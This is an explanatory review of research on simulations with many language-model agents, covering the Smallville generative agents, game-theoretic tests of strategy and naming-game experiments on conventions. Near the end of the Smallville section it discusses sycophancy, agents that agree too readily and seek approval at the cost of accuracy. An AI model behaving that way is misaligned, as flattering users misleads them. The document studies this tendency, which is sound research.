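# Emergent social and strategic behaviour in simulations with many language-model agents

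## What is a multi-agent language-model simulation, and what counts as emergent or strategic behaviour?

A multi-agent language-model simulation is a computer experiment in which several language models act in a shared environment, and each one's actions change what the others face next. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The environment may be a two-player game with a few lines of rules, a market, or a small town. Researchers describe the situation to each model in words, collect the replies, work out the consequences and repeat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations with anywhere from a handful to a million agents.

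Interest in these simulations grew quickly after 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues put twenty-five agents into a simulated town called Smallville. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of the field, covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Many such papers report that a group of agents did something nobody had told it to do, such as settling on a shared word or splitting into hostile camps. Others report that agents played a game shrewdly. Researchers call the first kind of behaviour "emergent" and the second "strategic", but they often use both terms loosely.

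### One turn of a simulation

In this literature, an agent is a language model plus ordinary code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's only record of its past is text that the harness has stored and inserted into the prompt.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reprint the prompt of a naming game, an experiment on how a population comes to share a word. In each round, the simulation's code draws two agents at random and sends each of them a text that starts with the rules. Both players pick F or J at the same moment, and both gain 100 points if the picks match or lose 50 if they differ. The text then lists the agent's earlier rounds, with both picks and the payoff, and its score so far. This text is both the agent's observation and its memory. Many simulations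 also include a persona in the prompt, a short description of the character the model is to play. The model replies in a fixed format with its pick and a reason. The code then compares the two picks, updates both scores, adds the round to both histories and draws the next pair.

Richer worlds need more than two letters. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, an agent writes what it wants to do in plain English, for instance that Alex makes breakfast. A separate process called the Game Master, which also runs on a language model, turns such sentences into events, as Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, explain. The Game Master decides what came of the attempt and updates the quantities that the experimenter wants to track, such as money or votes. It can block a purchase that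 the agent cannot afford. It then writes a new observation for every agent that would have noticed the event. In simplified symbols:

action ~ *p*( · | the agent's working memory)

event ~ *p*( · | the state of the world, the action)

Here *p* is the language model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and "~" means that the program draws one of them at random. A language model also writes the world's response, so a pattern in the group can come from the Game Master rather than the agents. Some researchers therefore restrict the actions agents can take and the effects those actions can have. In the Concordia simulation in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), agents act by answering a multiple-choice question, and an extra step checks that the effect on the other player fits the chosen answer.

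### What came before

Social scientists simulated groups long before language models existed, using agents that followed short written rules. In Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971, members of two groups live on a grid, and each one moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Once agents want more than about a third of their neighbours to be like them, the groups separate into blocks, although no agent wants segregation. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, agents wander over a grid gathering sugar, and a few end up rich. Anyone who doubted such a result could read the rules, change one and run the model again. Different rules can produce the same overall pattern, which modellers call equifinality, but researchers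 could at least read the rival rules. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point out that a language-model agent's decision rule lies in the model's weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read like a written rule. However, these agents can talk, and the modeller need not work out every payoff beforehand.

### Emergent behaviour

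In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the naming game experiment they ran. They use "emergence" to mean coordination across a whole population that arises from purely local interactions, without a central institution stepping in. On their strict reading, the incentives must also be local. An experiment that rewards agents for universal agreement, or tells them what the whole population is doing, cannot show whether local incentives would have been enough. The naming game meets this standard because each prompt describes two players and no population, and a pair's points don't depend on what other pairs do.

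Emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that arises from interaction between agents and that no prompt or rule specified.

Checking what the researchers specified means reading the code as well as the prompts. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the naming game's code trims each agent's list of names to the last one that matched, so it is trivial that the agent repeats that name. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the trimming acts within a pair. Different pairs first match on different names, and if every agent stuck to its first success, the population would stay divided. Their answer seems right about agreement across the population, which the trimming rule alone does not explain. The objection still applies to any claim that the repetition within pairs is a discovery.

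Researchers can test whether a pattern arose from interaction by using a null model, a version of the system with the supposed mechanism removed. Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the language-model agents with dummies that never react to anyone but make each choice as often as the real agents did. If the dummies produce the same consensus or polarisation, the conversations between agents have no identifiable role in explaining it. They report no results from this test.

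Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, offers a measure that researchers can compute from the record of a run. His agents each propose a whole number, the numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the group hears only "too high" or "too low". He looks for synergy, information that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone. Two coins give the idea: if a prize depends on whether they match, one coin says nothing about the prize and both together settle it. One of his tests computes

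*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

where *V* is the group's total error, *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k* (measured from an equal share of the target), and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the state of the whole predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of the parts do. A negative *S* proves little, because the sum counts the same information several times when agents behave alike. A positive *S* is not enough by itself either, since short records produce spurious information. Riedl therefore recomputes his measures on shuffled data. One kind of shuffle breaks the link between an agent and its guesses, and another shifts the agents' sequences against each other in time, so that each agent's own rhythm survives but the alignment between agents does not.

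### Strategic behaviour

An agent behaves strategically if it chooses actions by their expected effect on what others will do, and changes them when the incentives or the opponents change. Tests for this use terms from game theory. A payoff is the number of points a player gets from a combination of choices. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

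The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, A's payoff comes before B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1 point. Both would do better if they both cooperated, since each would then get 3.

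When the game is repeated, players can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments. A player using it cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*) points. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). A player who alternates, starting with a defection, gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²). With *w* at 0.9, the totals are 30, 14 and about 26, so cooperation is the best response. This holds as long as *w* is at least 2/3; below that, alternating scores higher than cooperating. Two players using tit-for-tat are therefore in equilibrium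 if another round is likely enough. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, so theory alone does not predict cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, each should defect in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first.

The cooperation rate alone is therefore weak evidence of an agent's strategy. Two agents that play tit-for-tat score three points each in every round, as do two that always cooperate, and the strategies can be told apart only when an opponent defects. Changing *w* also helps to identify strategic behaviour, because an agent that weighs the future should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon.

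The naming game, by contrast, has two equilibria, one where both players choose F and one where both choose J, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the game partly because a model cannot learn from the game theory in its training data which letter the players will settle on.

The design of a language-model agent does not guarantee that it plays a best response. Vezhnevets and colleagues maintain that Concordia agents do not optimise. Such an agent in effect answers the question "What does a person like this do in a situation like this?" They call this a logic of appropriateness, as opposed to a logic of consequence, following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. The model continues a text rather than playing out several futures and picking the best. If it appears to calculate its own interests, that may be because the prompt gave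 it the role of an economist. They allow that a designer could build reward-seeking into an agent. Their argument concerns one architecture in 2023 and sets no limit on what later models can do, but it is a good reason to infer strategy from how an agent's choices shift rather than from how sensible its stated reasons sound.

### Three kinds of claim

*The PIMMUR Principles* distinguishes four aims behind these simulations. For weighing evidence, these aims reduce to three kinds of claim: claims about human societies, about AI systems themselves, and about how to engineer a group of agents for a job.

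A claim about human societies needs data about humans. Vezhnevets and colleagues rank direct measurement as the strongest evidence. In such a test, researchers use the simulation to make a prediction, then observe real people in the same situation, and the results cannot have been in the model's training data. Agreement with an established theory ranks lower. It can mislead, because a study that checks its agents against an idealised mathematical model of society has compared one model with another. Lifelike dialogue is weaker evidence still. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for human judges' failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with a well-written justification.

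If the claim is about AI systems, researchers have to show that the behaviour belongs to the systems and not just to one run of one prompt. The agents need not resemble humans, and their oddities may be the finding. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single word in a personality description can alter how an agent acts, plans and reflects, so researchers have to repeat the run with other wordings, random seeds and models. Knowledge from training is less of a problem here than in a simulation meant to study people, because deployed agents have the same training. It is still a problem if the model behaves in a certain way only because it has recognised a famous experiment.

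Engineering claims need a measure of performance and a fair comparison, for instance with a single agent or with the same agents working separately. Designers may steer the group with prompts as much as they like, because these claims don't require the behaviour to be spontaneous. But evidence that agents coordinate does not show that they perform better. Riedl, for example, tests whether prompts change how ten agents complement one another, and says he does not try to show that a group beats one agent at the task.

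### Four rival explanations

For any striking behaviour in a group of agents, at least four explanations are open:

- The researchers asked for it in the prompt, as in a study of fake news whose agents read that they should show confirmation bias.
- The model recalled a known result, because the experiment or its outcome stood in the training data.
- The model imitated a familiar script and produced the move that usually follows in stories or conversations of that sort, whatever the incentives at hand.
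- The agents responded to one another's incentives, so that each one's choice depended on what the others did and stood to gain.

If two agents cooperate for fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, their behaviour has several possible explanations. The prompt may have urged fairness. The model may be repeating what it learned about the game, which was certainly in its training data. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider it invalid simply to ask a language model to play the game for this reason, though they note that many researchers accept the experiment if a different story disguises the game. The agents may also be following a pattern common in written dialogue, where polite partners usually stay polite. Or each agent may have cooperated because the other would otherwise have stopped. More than one explanation can be true in the same run, and only experiments that change the wording, the payoffs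 or the opponent can separate them.

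## How did the generative agents of Park et al. work, and what did they do?

Much of this field builds on the simulation in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put twenty-five agents into Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, and ran them for two simulated days. The agents had no payoffs and no game to win. Park and colleagues wanted characters that could populate a game, or play the other side when someone rehearses a difficult conversation. They therefore judged the agents on believability, meaning how convincing human judges find an agent's behaviour. An agent can be believable without doing what a real person would do.

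Park et al. use "generative agent" to mean a language model with a memory stream and procedures for reflection and planning. Every agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-4 by invitation only.

### The town and its residents

Smallville has a café, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, houses and shops. Park and colleagues drew the map by hand and wrote a paragraph about each resident. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family, has known the old couple next door for a few years, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as an initial memory. All twenty-five agents use the same model, so they differ only in their stored text and their place on the map.

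A server records each agent's location and current action, along with the state of each object. At every time step, it sends each agent a description of what is within its visual range, and the agent returns a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal." The program prompts the model to choose a suitable area of town for the action, then a room, then an object, and an ordinary path-finding routine walks the character there. The model can choose only places the agent has seen or knew about at the start. If the action involves an object, another call to the model determines the object's new state. For example, making an espresso changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". As in Concordia, a language model generates part of the world's response as well as the agents' behaviour.

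### The memory stream

A resident of Smallville accumulated far more observations than the model could read at once, unlike an agent in the naming game, whose whole history fits into its prompt. Summarising everything worked badly. When Park and colleagues gave the model a summary of all Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, it produced a bland answer about event collaborations and a clean café. They therefore had the program save everything and select a few records for each prompt.

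The memory stream is the full list of these records. Each record contains a sentence, when it was created and when it was last used. The simplest kind of record is an observation, such as "The refrigerator is empty." The program chooses among the records by computing three numbers for each.

Recency is 0.995 to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the record is new, following a prompt that gives brushing teeth as an example of 1 and a break-up as an example of 10. It rated cleaning a room at 2 and asking a crush out on a date at 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both texts into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, and takes the cosine of the angle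 between them:

relevance = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The three quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each one across the memories it is comparing. The lowest value becomes 0, the highest becomes 1 and the rest fall in between:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A memory's score is the sum of its three scaled values. The formula can weight these values differently, but Park and colleagues set every weight to 1. The program puts as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

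Suppose somebody asks Maria, one of the residents, what she is doing tomorrow evening, and her stream holds three records. The records and their numbers are invented.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | 0.995^*h* | Importance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella invited Maria to a party tomorrow at five | 20 | 0.905 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Maria is eating toast | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.35 |
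| Maria won a scholarship | 40 | 0.818 | 9 | 0.50 |

Rescaling gives these scores:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Toast | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Scholarship | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

If the prompt has room for only two memories, it will include the party and the scholarship but not the toast, even though the toast is the most recent.

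The rescaling matters more than the decay rate. At 0.995 per hour, a memory takes about 138 hours to lose half its recency, so over a two-day run the raw value falls only from 1 to about 0.79. Rescaling stretches that small gap over the whole range, so the toast gets a full point more for recency than the scholarship. Rescaling also makes a memory's score depend on what else is in the stream. If Maria had a fourth memory with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the relevance of the invitation would fall from 1 to 0.75. Recency is measured from the last time the program retrieved a memory, so a topic that an agent keeps talking about tends to stay near the top, which probably helps news to spread.

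### Reflection

Agents gave shallow answers when they had only observations to draw on. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the model picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but had never talked with in depth. The stream contained no statement that Klaus and Maria both cared about research, although many separate observations suggested it.

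The program therefore adds general statements to the stream through a step called reflection. This step starts when the importance scores of the agent's latest events add up to more than 150, which happened about two or three times a day. First, the program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. Next, it uses each question as a query to retrieve memories with the scoring formula. Finally, it asks the model to give five insights and cite the supporting records by number. A typical insight is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with four records cited as evidence.

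The program stores each insight as a new memory, with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so an agent builds a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria. A wrong inference can become evidence for later ones, because the retrieval formula ranks the model's inferences alongside the agent's observations.

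### Plans, reactions and conversation

A model that picks each action by what seems plausible at that moment tends to repeat itself. When Park and colleagues told the model about an agent named Klaus and the time of day and asked what he should do, it had him eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

Planning prevents this by fixing the day in advance. The program gives the model summaries of the agent and its previous day, then prompts it for a rough plan of the new day. The agent summary contains the agent's name, age and traits, and short texts on its character, its occupation and how it feels about its recent progress. The program rebuilds those texts from retrieved memories at regular intervals. The model returns five to eight items, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. It then divides items into hour-long pieces, and those into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. For Eddy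 Lin, a music student, the model divided an afternoon of composing into steps that included brainstorming at one o'clock and a break at four, with a snack and a short walk. The program works out the fine detail only for the near future, to save computation.

Plans are also stored in the memory stream, and they can change. At each time step, the program saves what the agent perceives and prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. In one example, Eddy's father John comes home early and sees him walking in the garden. The program looks up how the two are related and what John remembers about Eddy's walks, and adds a summary of both to the prompt. The model suggests that John could ask Eddy about his composition, and the program rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

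If the reaction involves speaking to someone, a conversation begins. The program writes John's first line from his memories of Eddy and his reason for speaking, then writes Eddy's reply from Eddy's memories of John and the conversation so far. They take turns until the model has one of them end the conversation. Each agent records what it heard, so news spreads through Smallville by conversation, without any channel that announces it to the whole town.

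### Testing the agents by interview

Park and colleagues first tested the agents one at a time. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. The questions ranged from "Who is running for mayor?" to what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. They recruited 100 judges through Prolific, an online service that finds people for studies. Each judge watched a replay of one agent's life, could read its memory stream, and then ranked five sets of answers to the same questions from most to least believable.

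The program produced four sets of answers, with different amounts of memory switched off. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote the fifth. For each agent, one crowdworker watched the replay, read the memory stream and answered in character. The first author checked one answer from each crowdworker and had four of the crowdworkers' sets rewritten. Park and colleagues intended the crowdworkers' answers as a check on basic competence and say that they do not represent the best that people could do.

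They turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, the system Microsoft's Xbox Live uses to rate players. A condition's rating rises when it ranks above another, and rises more when the other has a high rating.

| Condition | TrueSkill rating | Uncertainty (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
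| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 0.70 |

Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the program without memory, which makes it hard to treat the crowdworkers as a human standard. Either they put in little effort, or the judges rewarded something that gpt-3.5-turbo produces easily, such as complete and fluent answers. Taillandier and colleagues call this second possibility, a weakness in human judgement, the Fluency Fallacy.

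The test is weaker evidence about the design than the ratings suggest, because the reduced agents never went through the two simulated days themselves. All four versions answered as the same agent, at the end of a run in which that agent had used the full design, and the program withheld some of its memories during the interview. Park and colleagues chose this method because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. They expect that it understates the differences, since an agent without reflection would have acted differently during the run. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They introduced planning to improve behaviour over a day, but the interview cannot show whether it does, because no agent had to get through a day without a plan. They also removed the components in only one order, so the gap of 1.24 points for planning applies to an agent that has already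 lost its reflections.

Park and colleagues also report an effect size of *d* = 8.16 between the full design and the version without memory, and describe it as eight standard deviations. Cohen's *d* normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores, and in medicine or psychology a value of 0.8 counts as large. Park and colleagues instead divided by σ, the uncertainty in a TrueSkill rating. With four times as many judges, σ would fall by about half and *d* would double, although the agents' answers would be no better. The printed figures also don't yield 8.16 by the usual formula, since the ratings differ by 8.68, which is about 12.2 times the σ of 0.71.

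A more useful way to read the gap is to ask how often one condition would beat the other. TrueSkill assumes that performance varies from contest to contest, by default with a standard deviation of 25/6, or about 4.17. If Park and colleagues kept that default, the chance that the full design ranks above the version without memory is

Φ( 8.68 / √(2 × 4.17² + 0.72² + 0.70²) ) ≈ 0.93

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation gives about 0.69 for the full design against the version without reflection. Memory made a large difference to how the interviews came across, and reflection a moderate one.

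### Two days in Smallville

For the second evaluation, Park and colleagues let all twenty-five agents interact from the morning of 13 February to the end of Valentine's Day and tracked how two pieces of news spread. Sam Moore was standing for mayor, and Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, was planning a party there from five to seven on the 14th. At the start, only Sam knew about his candidacy and only Isabella knew about the party. At the end, the researchers asked every agent about both and searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had learned the news.

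The number of agents who knew about Sam's candidacy had risen from one (4% of the town) to eight (32%), and the number who knew about the party had risen from one to thirteen (52%). None of them had made the information up.

Park and colleagues also asked each agent, before and after, whether it knew of each of the others. They counted a relationship when both members of a pair answered yes, and computed the density of the network:

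density = 2 |*E*| / ( |*V*| (|*V*| − 1) )

Here |*V*| is the number of agents and |*E*| the number of pairs who know each other. Twenty-five agents can form 300 pairs. The density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222, so the average resident started with four mutual acquaintances and ended with about eighteen. Six of the 453 answers about knowing another agent were false. The measure would include even weak ties, such as two agents who had exchanged greetings in the park.

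Isabella invited friends and customers whenever she met them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café with Maria's help. That night Maria, who had a crush on Klaus, invited him, and he accepted. Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from someone else, five came.

Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three said they had a conflicting commitment, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go on the day. They probably missed it because of how the agents turn memories into plans. The prompt for a new day contains summaries of the agent and of its previous day, so an invitation that appears in neither summary has no direct way into the plan, even though it is still in the memory stream.

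In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) came close to the published party results with a very simple model whose agents had no reflections, plans or conversations. He asked a current language model, DeepSeek, how likely an agent would be to pass on the invitation to acquaintances of varying closeness and how likely it would be to attend. He then fitted two short formulas to its replies and ran them on a random acquaintance network of 25 agents. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 came, compared with the published 13 and 5.

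Itkin did not have Smallville's real network, and his result depends on the one he assumed. Only about 7 agents heard the news when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. The comparison with Smallville cannot be exact, because its agents started with four acquaintances on average, by Park and colleagues' density figure, and had well over ten after meeting one another. As a null model for the party, Itkin's model suggests that the number of informed agents depends mainly on who meets whom and how readily they talk, but it provides little evidence about whether the rest of the architecture is needed.

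In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that the agents' answers to the original yes-or-no question about starting a conversation were too sensitive to small changes in its wording. They instead had the model rate the likelihood from 0 to 10, and the program drew at random with that probability. Park and colleagues' 52% comes from a single run that used the older question. That run took several days and cost thousands of dollars, which explains why they did not repeat it, but one run cannot show how much the figure would vary.

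### What the researchers planted

The researchers supplied more of the party's setup than the single idea, given by a user to one agent, that the abstract of *Generative Agents* describes. Isabella's intention to hold a party came with its place, date and hours, and Maria's description included her crush on Klaus. Sam's candidacy was also in his initial memories. The residents' descriptions set out who was married to whom, who worked together and who already knew and liked whom, so news could spread through existing relationships from the first morning.

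The researchers did not list the guests, tell Maria to help decorate, tell Klaus to say yes, or instruct agents who had heard the news to repeat it. They also did not script the dates, the times of the meetings or the arrivals at the café. The spread of the invitation therefore counts as emergent behaviour, but it is a modest case because Isabella's goal nearly implies inviting people and the program encouraged agents who met to consider talking. Agents passing on news that was not their own is better evidence of emergence than Isabella's own invitations.

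### Errors and excessive agreeableness

Agents rarely invented whole events, but they added to what they remembered. Isabella knew that Sam was a candidate and told an interviewer that he would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her so. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the man who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. The language model had evidently drawn on its training data about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name, so agents' answers could include things they had never observed in the town.

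Retrieval also failed in ways that a person's memory rarely would. Tom told an interviewer that he was not sure whether there was a party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The program had retrieved the memory of his plan but not that of the invitation.

Other errors came from missing knowledge about places. Agents entered shops that had already closed, at about five o'clock. Some entered a one-person dormitory bathroom while it was occupied, because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people and the description didn't specify otherwise. As agents learned of more locations, they also chose odder ones, and several began having lunch at the bar. Park and colleagues think better descriptions could fix the shop and bathroom errors.

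The residents were too formal and too agreeable, which was harder to fix. Mei greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and told him it had been good talking to him as always. Other residents suggested ideas for Isabella's party that didn't fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely turned one down. Over time she took on their interests too, and said she was very interested in English literature when asked whether she liked it.

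Park and colleagues suggest that this may come from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and give answers that people rate as helpful, but they did not run an untuned model for comparison. Later work makes the explanation more credible. Taillandier and colleagues cite a study of several openly available models in which instruction tuning and training on human preferences narrowed the range of behaviour, so that different models acted more alike. They also report that such training affects what simulated people do as well as how politely they speak, and that agents tend to agree where real people would quarrel.

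*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval at the cost of accuracy, may be a harder problem for simulations than the narrow range of opinions that models express. The narrowing is largely a side effect, whereas developers directly train models to please users. The paper compares sycophancy to the way people give interviewers answers that make them look good. Training a model to be a better assistant may therefore make it worse at simulating a stubborn neighbour.

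Not all later models are as meek as Isabella. According to *SODE* (2026), a framework for analysing how agents behave in social dilemmas, instruction-tuned models often comply passively and let others exploit them. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, tend to pursue short-term gain in ways that undermine stable cooperation. The type of model therefore matters when interpreting cooperation in a simulation, because obliging models may agree as a result of their training rather than anything in the situation.

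The residents' tendency to agree also affects how to interpret the party. A resident who rarely says no will accept an invitation, help with the decorations and express interest in coming, because agreeing in conversation doesn't require them to attend. Four of the seven absentees expressed interest when interviewed.

### Believable behaviour without a test of strategy

Park and colleagues showed that a language model with a searchable memory can keep up a believable character in an interview, and that news can spread through a town of such characters by conversation alone. Both results were new in 2023. The evidence for the first is a controlled comparison, which has the limits of the interview method. The second result comes from a single run with one model, and the researchers did not also run the town with some mechanism removed. Neither result is about how real people behave. Park and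 other colleagues later studied that question by simulating about 1,000 real people and comparing the agents' answers with the people's own.

The study contains no evidence of strategic behaviour, and its design could not have produced much. Isabella gained nothing measurable if guests filled the café, and attending cost them nothing. Sam had no rival candidate during the two-day run, and Park and colleagues report no vote. They also did not vary the agents' incentives to test whether their behaviour changed.

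Contradictions in the dialogue can still look like tactics. In one conversation that Park and colleagues print, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch. Elsewhere, John tells a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. A simpler explanation than deception by Tom is that the program wrote the two passages from different memories, perhaps in different runs, and nothing kept them consistent.

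Most of what happened around the party is consistent with the model following a familiar script. It was trained on many stories like this one, in which a café owner planning a Valentine's party usually sends invitations and puts up decorations, and a character with a secret crush usually invites the other person. Familiarity does much to make the behaviour believable, but it also means the behaviour can be explained without supposing that the agents weighed one another's responses. In a footnote, Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters and say that phrases about agents acting or going somewhere are shorthand and don't imply genuine agency.

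Choi and colleagues came closer to an experiment, because they changed one thing and kept the rest the same. They ran three pairs of towns. In one town of each pair, the agents read a newspaper report about a swine flu epidemic on the evening before the party, and were prompted to reflect on it before planning the next day. Those agents had fewer conversations, spent less time in cafés, shops and parks, and attended the party less. On average, 1.33 of them were in the café during party hours, with large differences between runs. In a further town, the agents read about type 2 diabetes instead and did not withdraw in the same way, so the agents' behaviour depended on what they had read, not merely on whether it was about illness. However, avoiding crowds is a very well-known response to an epidemic, and an agent could do it without considering what any other agent would do.

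### What later simulations kept

Later researchers reused the parts of the design they needed. Choi and colleagues kept the whole cycle of memory, reflection, planning and action, but made the software more reliable. They required every reply to follow a fixed format, because invalid replies had often sent agents to a default option such as visiting the park. They also had the model reason step by step before nearly every decision. For interviews, they replaced the summary of a few retrieved memories with the full text of up to 1,000 relevant ones, which newer models can read at once. The original method often left out critical information, so some of the forgetfulness in Smallville may have come from the interview rather than from how the agents behaved during the day.

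Developers also changed the design to cut costs. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) describes a cheaper version that spread news about as widely as the original in the 25-person town. Humanoid Agents added basic needs and emotions, according to *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026). That paper criticises both Humanoid Agents and the original system because their designers write each persona by hand and then leave it fixed. This is only partly true of Smallville, where the starting paragraph is hand-written but the program keeps rebuilding the agent's summary from its memories. Isabella's new taste for literature shows that a character could change over time.

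Mesa-LLM, a library that researchers can use to build simulations, uses part of the retrieval formula. Its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* shows that it keeps the decay of 0.995 and the scaling from 0 to 1, but counts simulation steps instead of hours and has the model rate importance from 1 to 5. The developers had not yet implemented relevance, so a memory's score does not depend on the agent's situation. With this scoring, the party invitation in the example with Maria would rank last, at 0.99, compared with 1.00 for each of the other memories.

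Simulations with few possible actions can work without most of the generative agents' architecture. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five agents spend energy on every word they generate, and each day an agent can attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. Instead of using a memory stream and reflection, the prompt lists the agent's last ten rounds and recent entries for the other agents. Hansen and colleagues chose this design because earlier work on a simple society had found that plain action logs were enough for rich social behaviour. When they removed the log in a separate experiment, they found that agents had been using past results to judge which jobs were worth the risk.

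## Can agents settle on shared conventions and divide up a task without being told how?

The residents of Smallville started with friends, jobs and a party to plan, which makes it hard to tell how much their interaction added. Two much smaller experiments leave out almost all of this background. In the naming game, agents score points by making the same choice as their partner and have no other reason to prefer one choice over another. In Riedl's guessing task, a group succeeds only if its members' numbers add up to a hidden target, so they usually have to make different choices.

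### The naming game

A convention is an arbitrary choice that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on the left. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language models form conventions by having populations of agents play the naming game described in the first section. In the main version, 24 agents chose among ten letters, and each prompt listed the agent's last five games. The code shuffled the letters in every prompt so that none had an advantage from being listed first. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (each with 70 billion parameters) or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

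The prompt describes Player 1 as playing 100 rounds with Player 2, and the model has to choose what Player 1 should pick. But the code actually draws a new partner each time and lists them all as Player 2, so to the agent they look like one erratic partner.

Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten. With all four models, matches became more frequent until every agent in the population chose the same letter. Three of the models reached this consensus by population round 15. Each round has as many pairings as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 games by round 15. Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents converged in a similar number of rounds, and populations also reached agreement with a pool of 26 letters.

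Populations don't always agree, however. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, ran a variant with 150 agents on three small open models. One agent proposes a word, and the model answers yes or no when asked whether to add it to the other agent's list. After a yes, the code makes both agents drop every other word. According to the abstract, the agents always reach consensus, but those running on the model phi3 at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are) still held about 30 words each when the run ended. The wording of the question may be part of the reason, because "no" is a sensible answer when the word is already on the list, yet the code treats it as a failure to recognise the word. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings.

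### A bias that appears during play

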